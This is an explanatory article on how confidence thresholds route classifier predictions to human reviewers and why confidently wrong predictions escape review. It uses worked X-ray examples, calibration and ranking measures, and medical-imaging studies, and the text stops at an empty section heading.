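# Confidently Wrong Predictions That Escape Confidence-Based Human Review

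## How a confidence threshold decides which cases a person reviews

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one category from a fixed list, such as "normal" or "pneumonia" for a chest X-ray, or "genuine" or "fraudulent" for a card payment. Most classifiers also report a confidence for each answer, usually the probability that the model gives to the category it chose. Organisations that run a classifier on thousands of cases a day can use this number to decide which cases staff review. Under this arrangement, called confidence-based routing, a person reviews each case whose confidence falls below a set threshold, and the system acts on the other predictions without review. Routing therefore removes errors only when the wrong predictions have low confidence. A confident error, meaning a wrong prediction at or above the threshold, is not reviewed.

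C. K. Chow, an engineer who worked on character recognition, derived an optimal rejection rule in 1957 and analysed it further in a 1970 paper, reprinted in Agrawala's collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). For Chow, rejecting a pattern meant setting it aside for a second scan or manual inspection. Researchers now call this a "reject option" or "selective classification". In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues distinguish two reasons to reject a case. It may be ambiguous, because the categories overlap there or the model is too simple to separate them, or it may be novel, unlike anything in the training data. They write that a rule based on the model's own output can catch ambiguous cases, but its quality depends heavily on the confidence measure. Catching novel cases usually requires a separate novelty detector, which scores how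 unlike the training data an input is.

### One case, from raw scores to a decision

Take an invented hospital service that sorts chest X-rays into three categories: pneumonia, collapsed lung and normal. The model is a neural network. It takes in the pixels and produces one raw score per category, called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. With scores z₁, z₂ and z₃, the probability of the first category is

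p₁ = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

and likewise for the other two. Suppose an X-ray gets scores of 5, 2 and 1. The exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, and dividing by their sum gives 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The prediction is pneumonia, with a confidence of 93.6%. A second X-ray gets 3, 2 and 1, which comes out as 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The prediction is again pneumonia, at 66.5%. With the threshold at 90%, the system accepts the first prediction and sends the second X-ray to a radiologist.

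The probabilities always add up to 100%, whatever the image shows. They depend only on the gaps between scores, so scores of −5, −8 and −9 give the top class the same 93.6% as scores of 5, 2 and 1.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, write the same procedure as two functions, a classifier and a function that scores each case. The system outputs the classifier's prediction if the score reaches the threshold and abstains otherwise. The highest softmax probability is a popular choice of score, but developers can use a different one without changing the rest of the procedure.

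Doctors can also make mistakes on the cases a model refers to them. In *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, Konuk, Welch and colleagues (2024) counted both kinds of mistake, using ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients at 20 centres. If the model's certainty exceeded the threshold, its diagnosis stood; if not, a doctor's diagnosis replaced it. About 14 doctors had assessed each examination, which let the researchers measure the doctors' mistakes. The combined results were best at a certain level of referral and got worse when more cases went to doctors.

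### Coverage, selective risk and the review budget

Suppose the X-ray service receives 10,000 cases a day and the model gets 200 of them wrong. The threshold sends 1,000 cases to radiologists, who correct the 140 errors among them. The other 60 errors are among the 9,000 accepted cases.

Coverage is the share of all cases that the system accepts, here 90%. Selective risk is the error rate among accepted cases, here 60 in 9,000, or 0.67%. The review budget is the number or share of cases that people can review, here 1,000 a day, or 10%.

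The threshold works well by ordinary standards. The 1,000 cases it selects for review contain 140 errors, while a random 1,000 would contain about 20. The error rate is 2% over all cases and 0.67% over the accepted ones, but that still leaves 60 errors a day, or nearly 22,000 a year.

The calculation also assumes that the radiologists never make a mistake. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, prove that review raises overall accuracy only if the reviewers are right more often than the model on the cases they receive. In the example, the model is right on 860 of the 1,000 reviewed cases, so the radiologists must be right more than 86% of the time. If they are right on 95% of these harder cases, they make 50 errors, and the day's total is 110 errors instead of 60. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction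 and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, calculate the break-even price of a review by dividing the cost of the errors that review prevents by the share of cases reviewed. In the example, with perfect reviewers and equally costly errors, a review pays for itself if it costs less than 14% of what an error costs.

An operator can set the threshold using a cost per review, a ceiling on selective risk or a floor under coverage. A hospital with a fixed number of radiologists uses a coverage floor, because the number of cases they can review determines how many the system must accept. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) proved in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* that all three approaches lead to the same strategy. The system ranks cases by their true expected loss, which is the chance of a mistake when all errors are equally serious. It then accepts cases in order, starting with the lowest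 expected loss, until it reaches the limit set by the review cost, risk ceiling or coverage floor.

### Chow's rule and the probabilities it needs

Chow's rule sets the threshold by comparing the loss from an error with the loss from a review. A correct answer has a loss of 0, an error has a loss of 1, and a review has a loss of c, which is between 0 and 1. If p is the true probability that the model's chosen category is right, accepting the prediction has an expected loss of 1 − p, so review is better when 1 − p is greater than c. The optimal policy is therefore to send a case to review when its highest class probability is below 1 − c, and to accept the prediction otherwise.

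If a review costs a fifth as much as an error, the threshold is 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through this case for two categories and points out that the exact confidence doesn't matter above the threshold, since predictions at 88% and 96% are both accepted without review. The X-ray service's threshold of 90% is right if a review costs a tenth as much as an error.

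Chow's analysis also shows that removing each further error takes more reviews as the threshold rises, so an operator cannot simply raise it until the errors disappear. At a threshold of 90%, the prediction for a case just below the threshold has one chance in ten of being wrong, so radiologists must review ten more such cases, on average, to remove one more error. At 99%, they must review a hundred. Errors are much more common among the most doubtful cases, which go to review first. The 1,000 reviews in the example averaged one error in every seven cases.

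A single threshold is wrong when errors differ in cost, as they often do. Yu and colleagues studied a classifier that uses weather and river-flow data to estimate whether the Columbia River at The Dalles is warmer than 18°C, a level that can impair salmon. In their illustrative costs, a missed warm day counts as 100, a false alarm as 3 and a review as 1. If the reviewer is always right, a prediction of "safe" needs review once its chance of error passes 1%, while a prediction of "too warm" needs it only past 33%. They compared a range of routing policies on later years from the same river, and Chow's rule applied to the model's confidence had the lowest cost, 0.416 per day. A learned estimator that combined six groups of signals had a cost of 0.567, although it was slightly better at telling wrong predictions from right ones. The study covers one river and one set of invented costs, but it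 gives a reason not to assume that a more sophisticated method must beat a confidence threshold on familiar data.

The reasoning above assumes that p is the true probability, but a deployed system has only the softmax output, which is an estimate. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says that knowing the probabilities exactly is impossible in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that when the estimates contain errors, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections, and proposes a separate threshold for each category. Calibration (how closely confidence matches accuracy) and ranking (how well confidence places wrong predictions below right ones) are therefore separate from the rule itself.

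Chow's rule also assigns the same penalty to every review, as if reviewers were equally good at everything. Learning to defer drops that assumption by training the model together with a router that accounts for the reviewers' strengths and weaknesses. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced the method and showed that ordinary rejection is the special case in which the reviewer's expected loss is constant. Its hypothetical example is a model that is poor at detecting non-pigmented melanoma. A confidence rule would pass such cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, it is better to keep the model's answer. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) supplied a training procedure that needs only samples of the expert's decisions. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) states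 that the optimal rule defers a case when the expert's probability of being right on it is at least as high as the probability of the most likely category. In practice, the model still has to estimate the latter probability, and if that estimate is wrongly high, the case stays with the model.

### When incoming cases differ from the training cases

Probabilities that were accurate when the service opened can become inaccurate even if the model stays the same, because the cases change. A difference between the cases a model was trained on and those it receives in use is called a distribution shift. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) classifies these shifts by what has changed.

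A new scanner changes the image while the patient's anatomy stays the same. For example, a model may learn to outline brain tumours on scans from a high-resolution 3-tesla research machine and then be used in clinics with ordinary 1.5-tesla machines. This change is sometimes called acquisition shift. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), among other papers, classes it as covariate shift, the general term for a change in the inputs that leaves the relation between input and correct answer intact. The model learned only an approximation of that relation from the old images, and the approximation may be inaccurate on the new ones.

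A change in how common a disease is, called prevalence shift, can make a model's probabilities wrong even when every image resembles the training data. Suppose one in ten training X-rays showed pneumonia, and 90% of those with a particular lung pattern were pneumonia cases. If the model is then used in a clinic where only one X-ray in a hundred shows pneumonia, Bayes' rule puts the probability of pneumonia given the same pattern at about 45%. The model still outputs 90%, so the system still accepts its pneumonia predictions for this pattern, although more than half are now wrong. Engineers can often fix this by rescaling the outputs, but according to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), the fix relies on no other shift being present. A change of scanner can affect the outputs in much the same way, so the cause is hard to tell from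 the outputs alone.

A known disease can also take a new form, such as a strain of pneumonia that spreads through the lungs in an unfamiliar pattern. Castro and colleagues call this manifestation shift, and see no way to correct for it without strong assumptions about how the appearance has changed. The right answer is still on the model's list of labels, unlike with an unseen class, which is a category absent from training. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a new disease that appears during a pandemic and treats it as one more change in the patient population. It is a worse problem for routing than the other changes because every label the model can choose is wrong. Softmax still divides 100% among pneumonia, collapsed lung and normal, and the patient reaches a radiologist only if the highest share is below 90%.

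Konuk and colleagues caution that a confidence threshold tuned on validation data, the cases developers set aside for choosing such settings, may not suit new hospitals or devices, and that operators would have to collect data from them to reset it.

### No feedback from accepted cases

Each time a radiologist overrules the model, the hospital learns of one error and can count it, study it or add it to the training data. Cases accepted without review leave no such record. Chow (1970) also calls a wrong answer an "undetected error" and notes that a machine can easily count its rejects, but identifying an error takes further information, usually from human inspection. Castro and colleagues likewise note that medical imaging data arrive without true labels after deployment, which makes performance difficult or impossible to assess.

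Chow offered a way to estimate the number of errors without looking for them. If the probabilities are correct, an X-ray accepted at 93.6% adds 0.064 to the expected number of errors, and summing these amounts over all accepted cases gives the total. But the method uses the same probabilities as the threshold. Where they are too high, the system accepts cases it should have referred, and the estimate of its errors is also too low.

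Suppose the hospital installs a new scanner and the errors among accepted cases rise from 60 a day to 300, while the review queue still holds 1,000 cases with 140 errors among them. Selective risk rises from 0.67% to 3.3%, but the radiologists review the same number of cases and correct the same number of mistakes as before. The 300 misread X-rays are not in the queue, and the system receives no signal that any of those predictions were wrong.

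## What a confident error is, and why good calibration does not prevent it

Confident errors, which some papers call silent failures, are one of four possible outcomes under confidence-based routing. On an ordinary day at the X-ray service, the 10,000 predictions divide as follows:

| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Confidence 90% or more** (system acts on it) | 8,940 | 60 confident errors |
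| **Confidence below 90%** (radiologist reviews it) | 860 | 140 |

Which errors count as confident depends on the threshold. A wrong prediction at 92% is a confident error at this hospital, but a hospital with a threshold of 95% would send the same X-ray to a radiologist. Rescaling the model's confidence also changes which errors count, even if its predictions stay the same.

Confident errors differ from miscalibration, which is a mismatch between confidence and accuracy over many predictions. A well-calibrated model gets about one in twenty of its 95% confidence predictions wrong, so a single such error doesn't show that a model is miscalibrated. A model can also be badly calibrated without making confident errors, for example if it reports 60% confidence on cases it always gets right.

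An ambiguous image is consistent with more than one diagnosis. If 55% of patients with a certain faint shadow have pneumonia, a good model gives a probability of about 55%, which is low enough that a radiologist reviews the X-ray. The same shadow leads to a confident error only if the model gives a probability of 90% or more and is wrong. Confident errors also occur on images that a radiologist would find easy.

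An adversarial input is an image that somebody has deliberately altered to change the model's prediction, often too slightly for a person to notice. Such inputs can cause confident errors, but so can ordinary, unaltered images.

### Calibration and ranking

Suppose the model is perfectly calibrated and its confidence is exactly 99% for all 9,000 accepted X-rays. Then 1% of the predictions, or 90, are wrong. These errors have the same confidence as the 8,910 correct predictions, so no threshold can separate the two groups. With a threshold of 99% or lower, the system accepts all 90 errors, and with a higher one it sends all 9,000 X-rays to radiologists.

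Real confidence values are more spread out, but if the model is calibrated, predictions at 99% still include an average of one error in every hundred. Calibration does give the hospital an upper limit on the expected error rate. If every accepted prediction has a confidence of at least 90%, that rate is at most 10%, or 900 errors in 9,000 accepted X-rays.

To find the errors, the hospital needs good ranking, meaning that the model gives wrong predictions lower confidence than right ones. A model can rank perfectly and still be badly calibrated. If a model reported 52% confidence whenever it was right and 51% whenever it was wrong, reviewing every prediction below 51.5% would catch every error.

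*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) simulates two models that make identical predictions on 10,000 cases. The first model's confidence is the true probability that its prediction is right, which varies evenly between 0 and 100%. The second model's confidence is the same value rescaled to between 90% and 100%, which makes it far too confident but keeps the cases in the same order. The calibration error, where 0 is perfect, is 0.02 for the first model and 0.45 for the second. Yet both models have the same 82% chance of giving a randomly chosen right prediction more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. This chance is called the error-detection AUC, and guessing would give 50%.

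Calibration still matters for choosing the threshold. At a threshold of 90%, the first simulated model accepts about a tenth of the cases and the second all of them. An operator who knew the second model was overconfident could set its threshold at 99% and accept exactly the same cases as with the first.

Bernhardt and colleagues also compared nine confidence scores on six sets of medical images, including chest X-rays, retinal photographs and breast ultrasound. Several came from methods known for better calibration, but none was consistently better than the plain softmax probability at telling wrong predictions from right ones. The softmax probability did well above chance on every dataset, but on most of them it still missed many errors with the threshold set to flag 20% of the correct predictions.

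### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of predictions that are right. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

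For the X-ray service, take two bins, one on each side of the threshold. The model is right on 99.33% of the accepted cases and 86% of the reviewed ones. Suppose its average confidence is 98% in the first group and 80% in the second. The gaps are 1.33 and 6 percentage points, so

ECE = 0.9 × 0.0133 + 0.1 × 0.06 = 0.018

That calibration error is low, but the model still makes 60 confident errors a day. The formula uses only the number of right answers in each bin, not which answers are right. ECE would be the same if a different 60 of the 9,000 accepted predictions were wrong, even the 60 with the highest confidence.

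### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the most common way to repair calibration after training. Engineers divide all of a model's raw scores by one number, the temperature T, before applying softmax. They choose T on validation data, usually to maximize the overall probability of the correct answers. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it. The predicted category never changes, because dividing by T leaves the largest score the largest.

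The first X-ray in the earlier example had scores of 5, 2 and 1 and a confidence of 93.6%. With T = 2, the scores become 2.5, 1 and 0.5, and the confidence falls to 73.6%. The second X-ray, with scores of 3, 2 and 1, goes from 66.5% to 50.6%. If the threshold stays at 90%, both go to a radiologist, but the first still ranks above the second in confidence.

When there are only two categories, temperature scaling cannot change the order of cases at all. Confidence then depends on a single quantity, the gap d between the higher score and the lower one:

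confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T))

At any temperature, a larger gap gives a higher confidence, so scaling does not change the order of the cases. A hospital that reviews the 1,000 lowest-confidence cases each day would review the same cases, with the same errors among them, before and after scaling.

With three or more categories, confidence depends on the gaps between the top score and each of the others, so changing the temperature T can change which of two cases has the higher confidence. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with scores of −2, −3 and −3 for one case and 0, −0.1 and −3 for another. The first case has the higher confidence at T = 1 (57.6% against 51.2%), but the second does at T = 3 (42.8% against 41.1%). Rabanser and Papernot expect such reversals to be rare, and cite other researchers who measured small improvements in ranking from temperature scaling.

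*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (Maganti, 2026) tested temperature scaling on a two-category task, marking each pixel of a retinal photograph as blood vessel or background. Scaling did not improve the choice of pixels to refer to a person. The test is weak because the model was already well calibrated, and scaling left its ECE at about 0.04. The source of the uncertainty score did matter. A score based on how much the prediction varied when the image was flipped or rotated had an error-detection AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.72 for a score based on randomly switching off parts of the network.

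### The area under the risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve shows how well a model ranks its predictions. It plots selective risk against coverage, which grows from only the most confident case to all cases as the threshold falls. The area under the curve is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so a smaller area is better.

Two hypothetical models each make five predictions and get one wrong. The wrong prediction has the second-highest confidence of the five in the first model and the lowest in the second.

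| Cases accepted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk, error ranked second | 0% | 50% | 33% | 25% | 20% | 25.7% |
| Risk, error ranked last | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 4.0% |

Both models are 80% accurate, but the first has an area of 0.257 and the second has an area of 0.040, which is the smallest possible for a model with one error in five. The difference of 0.217, called the excess area, measures how much bad ranking adds to the first model's area.

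The full area also depends on the model's error rate. Bernhardt and colleagues preferred the error-detection AUC because a more accurate model can have a lower curve even if its confidence scores are no better at separating correct predictions from errors.

### Brain tumours: 15 of 19 errors above 90% confidence

In *From Classification to Clinical Trust*, Pagonis, Plomaritis and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to distinguish between two kinds of brain tumour, gliomas and meningiomas, on MRI scans. Gliomas grow within the brain and need urgent treatment, while meningiomas usually form a separate mass that doctors can often manage less aggressively. Their training method used label smoothing, which discourages extreme confidence by setting the target for the right answer slightly below 100%.

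On 450 test patients, the network was 96% accurate, with an ECE of 0.0165. It made 19 errors, misclassifying 16 gliomas as meningiomas and three meningiomas as gliomas.

| Confidence | Cases | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 435 | 15 | 96.6% |
| 70% to 90% | 15 | 4 | 73% |
| Below 70% | 0 | 0 | – |

A hospital that sent every case below 90% confidence to a doctor would review 15 cases and catch 4 errors. It would act on the other 15 errors, and its error rate would fall only from 4.2% over all cases to 3.4% over the accepted ones. With perfect ranking, 15 reviews would have caught 15 errors.

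Pagonis and colleagues conclude that confidence alone cannot reliably flag the wrong diagnoses. This is consistent with the network's good calibration, because a well-calibrated model with an average confidence of 96.6% on 435 cases should still get about 15 of them wrong. Confidence also ranked the cases better than it seems from the fact that 15 of the 19 errors were above 90%. Since 97% of all predictions were above 90%, about 18 of the 19 errors would have been there by chance. The 15 cases below 90% were more than seven times as likely to be wrong as the rest. The confidence bands do not show how the errors above 90% are distributed, so a threshold of 95% or 99% might catch more of them, but it would also send more cases to review.

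Some of the misdiagnosed tumours looked atypical. Two of the meningiomas seemed to lie inside the brain, as a glioma would. The researchers set aside errors on scans with clear features of the true tumour type and showed clinicians a selection of the rest. Even in some of these scans, the clinicians found nothing to explain the mistake. The review was small and the clinicians knew the network's answers, but it suggests the errors include both ambiguous cases and plain failures of the model.

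The researchers also tested adversarial inputs by shifting each point of a scan slightly in the direction most likely to change the prediction. At the middle of three strengths, this reversed 57% of the predictions tested, while random noise of the same size reversed none. The 19 errors in the main test came from scans without these shifts.

### Bone lesions: no examined error above 78%

In *A Calibrated Deep Learning Framework Integrating Spatial Annotations and Clinical Metadata*, Ocak and Çatak (2026) describe a network that seemed to make no highly confident errors. It sorted 3,746 X-rays into normal bone, benign lesions and malignant tumours with 96% accuracy. They ran the experiment three times, each time splitting the data into five parts and testing on each part in turn. From the best-performing part of each run, they took the five most confident errors in each category, 45 in all.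 None had a confidence above 78%, and the misread malignant tumours reached 76% at most. They suggest that a person should review every prediction with a confidence below 80%, which would have caught all 45 errors.

The low confidence of these errors is only weakly reassuring, because the network had low confidence in nearly all its predictions. Its accuracy was 96% and its ECE was 0.26, so its average confidence was about 70% if it was underconfident throughout. The paper's examples of correctly identified malignant tumours had confidences between 64% and 71%, lower than those of some of the errors. A threshold of 80% would therefore send many correct predictions to review as well. Ocak and Çatak acknowledge the extra workload and say that they did not derive the threshold from a formal analysis.

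Better calibration would remove the apparent safety margin. In a trial on one part of the data, a temperature of 0.313 cut the network's ECE from 0.27 to 0.018. Dividing the scores by 0.313 roughly triples the gaps between them, so the confidence of an error at 78% would rise to at least 98%, and that of one at 67% to at least 90%. The best temperature would differ somewhat for the networks that made the 45 errors, but scaling of this size would turn those errors into confident errors at a threshold of 90% without changing any prediction.

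A lower ECE also did not mean that a version of the network was more accurate. Versions that received the whole X-ray had a lower ECE, about 0.20, than the version that received a crop around the lesion. But their accuracy, averaged over the three categories, was 80%, compared with 94% for the cropped version.

The failure analysis leaves out 12 of the 15 test parts, and it is unclear which version of the network it describes. It lists six malignant tumours misread as normal, but the main results count only four across all three runs combined.

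Neither study tested its network on data from elsewhere. The bone X-rays all came from one public collection, and the network received crops of lesions that experts had already outlined. Its highest confidence on those images was 78%, but it could be higher at another hospital, because softmax can return anything up to 100% if a new image produces a large enough gap between scores. In the brain scan study, the gliomas and meningiomas came from separate collections with no record of the hospital, so the network may have learned differences between the collections as well as between the tumours. If so, its confidence could be misplaced on scans from a new site.

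### Why selective classifiers fall short of a perfect ordering

A perfect ordering accepts every correct prediction before any wrong one. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, explains how to calculate the accuracy of such an ordering, which is the highest possible at each level of coverage. If a model is right on a share *a* of all cases, accuracy among accepted cases stays at 100% until coverage reaches *a*. After that, only errors are left to accept, so accuracy falls to *a* divided by coverage. The X-ray model is right on 98% of cases, so a perfect ordering would give it 100% accuracy at 90% coverage. Its actual accuracy there is 99.33%, which is 0.67 percentage points lower.

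Rabanser and Papernot call this shortfall the selective-classification gap and prove an upper limit on it made up of five parts:

- **Noise in the cases themselves.** Some images do not determine the answer, so even the best possible model gets some of them wrong.
- **Approximation error.** The model may be too simple to learn the relation between image and diagnosis.
- **Ranking error.** The confidence score places some cases that the model is likely to get wrong above others that it is likely to get right.
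- **Statistical noise.** A limited number of test cases gives an uncertain estimate of the gap. This part shrinks with the square root of the number of cases.
- **Everything else**, mainly incomplete training and distribution shift.

The parts can overlap, and a larger model often reduces both approximation error and ranking error, so the formula does not cleanly divide a hospital's errors among five causes. The experiments do show that individual causes matter. A small language model had an excess area of 0.018 on the easiest quarter of a set of multiple-choice exam questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. Replacing it with a model three times the size reduced the excess area over all the questions from 0.107 to 0.082.

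Rabanser and Papernot tested the effect of calibration by training three kinds of network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. Temperature scaling improved ECE for all three but left the gap largely unchanged. An ensemble, which averages the outputs of five separately trained networks, reduced the gap the most. Averaging can change the order of cases because the five networks may agree about one image and disagree about another, even when a single network gave both the same score.

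They also trained a small second network to predict the first one's mistakes from its internal features. On CIFAR-100 and on a set of car photographs, the second network predicted mistakes better than softmax confidence did, with or without temperature scaling. The features therefore contained information about likely errors that was missing from the confidence score. The second network added little for ensembles.

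The evidence for ensembles is weaker in medical imaging. Bernhardt and colleagues found that ensembles of three networks were more accurate but not consistently better at separating correct predictions from incorrect ones. Part of the disagreement may come from the measures, since excess area tends to shrink when a model makes fewer errors, while the error-detection AUC depends only on how predictions are ranked by confidence. The studies also used different images and ensemble sizes.

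Rabanser and Papernot found that distribution shift widened the gap, including in an experiment with tissue images from a different hospital. Confident errors also became more common among the accepted cases.

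## Why confidence stays high when the input is unfamiliar

A classifier can assign 95% confidence to an X-ray unlike anything in its training data, for at least four reasons. It has no label for "none of these". Its scores can keep growing as inputs move away from the training data. It may rely on a cue that the unfamiliar image also contains. Finally, engineers fitted its calibration and threshold to old cases. Fixing one of these problems often doesn't fix the others.

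### A disease with no label

Suppose the X-ray service receives a patient with a lung disease that was absent from the training data. The model's confidence depends only on how the image compares with the three categories it was trained on. If the shadows look much more like pneumonia than the other two, the scores might be 6, 2 and 1, which gives pneumonia a confidence of 97.6%. At best, that number means the patient almost certainly has pneumonia if the answer is one of the three. It doesn't account for the chance that the answer is something else.

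Confidence tends to fall on images of unseen classes, but often not far enough for a confidence threshold to catch them. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as cars and dogs, then showed it photographs of house numbers. Its average confidence was 80% on the house numbers and 95% on new photographs from the ten categories. A threshold low enough to accept 95% of those new photographs would also have accepted 78% of the house numbers. When a network trained on handwritten digits was shown letters, a threshold set the same way would still have accepted 37% of them.

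In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria and tested them on a mixture that included 60 other classes. The classifiers were about 80% accurate on the ten known classes. On the mixture, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time when its confidence was at least 90%. That figure depends on how much of the mixture comes from the unseen classes, since every prediction for those is wrong.

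### Extrapolation in ReLU networks

Many neural networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built from ReLUs and ordinary weighted sums divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, the score of every category is a linear formula:

score of category k = vₖ · x + aₖ

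Here x is the list of input values (such as pixel brightnesses), vₖ is a list of weights (one per input value), and aₖ is a constant. Both vₖ and aₖ change from region to region.

Hein and colleagues proved that, for almost any input, multiplying every value by the same number α drives the network's confidence in some category toward 100% as α grows without limit. The exceptions are rare inputs for which two categories tie exactly. The theorem requires that no two categories have identical weights within a region, because their scores would then rise together and they would share the probability. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that breaks this condition.

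In the proof, the input αx moves outward along a straight ray as α increases. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one can never re-enter it. Because there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually reaches one that it never leaves. In that region, the score of category k is α(vₖ · x) + aₖ, which is linear in α. The category with the largest slope eventually has the highest score, and its lead over each of the others grows linearly with α.

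Take two categories whose scores differ by 2α:

| α | Score difference | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 88% |
| 2 | 4 | 98.2% |
| 5 | 10 | 99.995% |

Temperature scaling with T = 2 would halve each difference between logits, but doubling α would restore it. No fixed temperature removes the effect, and a confidence threshold cannot catch these inputs.

Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum and cannot be scaled up indefinitely. They tested whether the construction still works in practice. For the CIFAR-10 network, they had to multiply random noise by a median of 8.1 to reach 99.9% confidence. When they forced the pixels back into the valid range, confidence stayed above 95% for more than 99% of the images. Valid images of this kind therefore exist, but they are noise patterns that no hospital scanner would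 produce. The theorem is more relevant to inputs without a natural maximum, such as a laboratory value entered in the wrong unit.

High confidence far from the training data comes from the network's architecture. A radial-basis network, by contrast, becomes less confident there because it computes its scores from the distance between the input and stored examples, and each example's influence fades to zero with distance. Suppose one stored example puts the score for pneumonia 5 points above the score for normal, and this lead shrinks by a factor of exp(−d²) at distance d. Confidence is then 99.3% at the example itself, 86% at a distance of 1 and 52% at a distance of 2. Hein and colleagues proved that such networks approach equal probabilities for all categories far from the training data. They described getting the same guarantee for a class of neural networks as an important open problem.

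On realistic images, ordinary networks often behave more like this than the theorem might suggest. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight image and text datasets, with changes such as added noise or sketches in place of photographs. The further the inputs were from the training data, the closer the predictions came to a constant, which was the best answer a network could give without seeing the input. Unfamiliar inputs matched the patterns in the network's weights less well, so their signal shrank from layer to layer until the network's built-in constants determined the output. Adversarial inputs were among the exceptions.

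For a classifier, the constant is the share of each category in the training data. If ten categories are equally common, the network's confidence in each drifts towards 10% on unfamiliar inputs, low enough for a threshold to send the case to human review. But if 95% of the training X-rays were normal, the network drifts towards predicting "normal" with 95% confidence. That is above the X-ray service's 90% threshold, so the service would accept the prediction. This tendency therefore offers little protection where disease is rare.

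### Cues that carry over to unfamiliar images

A network learns whatever cues separate the categories in its training data, even if they have nothing to do with the disease. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) documented such a cue in 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, but in only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana. An image's source was therefore a good guide to the diagnosis.

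A network trained to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from was right on more than 99.9% of X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but the network could identify the system from most parts of the image alone.

A pneumonia network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on a mixture of X-rays from both sites. AUC is the chance that a random pneumonia case gets a higher score than a random case without pneumonia. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Within a single site, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, the network's AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. It was 0.815 at a third site, in Indiana.

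To isolate the cause, the researchers built training sets that differed only in how pneumonia cases were divided between Mount Sinai and the NIH. When 5% of patients at each site had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on new X-rays from those two sites and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new X-rays from the two sites and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The difference between 0.899 and 0.641 was statistically significant. The drop within Indiana, from 0.732 to 0.641, could be due to chance, because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia.

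Zech and colleagues' results show how a confident error could arise, although they did not count such errors. If a healthy patient's X-ray from a new hospital has a marker like Mount Sinai's, the marker raises the pneumonia score just as it did in training. They also note that many X-rays of collapsed lungs in the NIH collection show the chest tube inserted as treatment, so a network that learned to detect the tube could miss a collapsed lung in an emergency patient who has not yet been treated.

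*Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) attributes much of the overconfidence on unfamiliar images to fine visual detail. It argues that distribution shifts mainly alter fine patterns, which networks use as shortcuts to very confident predictions. It proposes filtering out some of this detail during training, but too much filtering can blur differences that the network needs on familiar images and make it underconfident there.

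A network's features can also change too little when the image changes. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features for a small classifier. They added simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur to satellite and aerial images. Features changed less in encoders pretrained on satellite and aerial images than in those pretrained on everyday photographs. The similarity between features of clean and damaged images was about 0.82 for the first group and 0.61 for the second, where 1 means the same overall arrangement. The first group was no more accurate, and about 14% of its test images had both a larger than usual change in features and a wrong prediction above 90% confidence, compared with 6% for the second group.

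Lehmann and colleagues suggest that if the features barely change, the classifier gets no signal to lower its confidence. The evidence is a correlation across a few encoders that also differ in size and design. One encoder, Panopticon, had stable features but was still the least overconfident.

### Calibration fitted to an old disease rate

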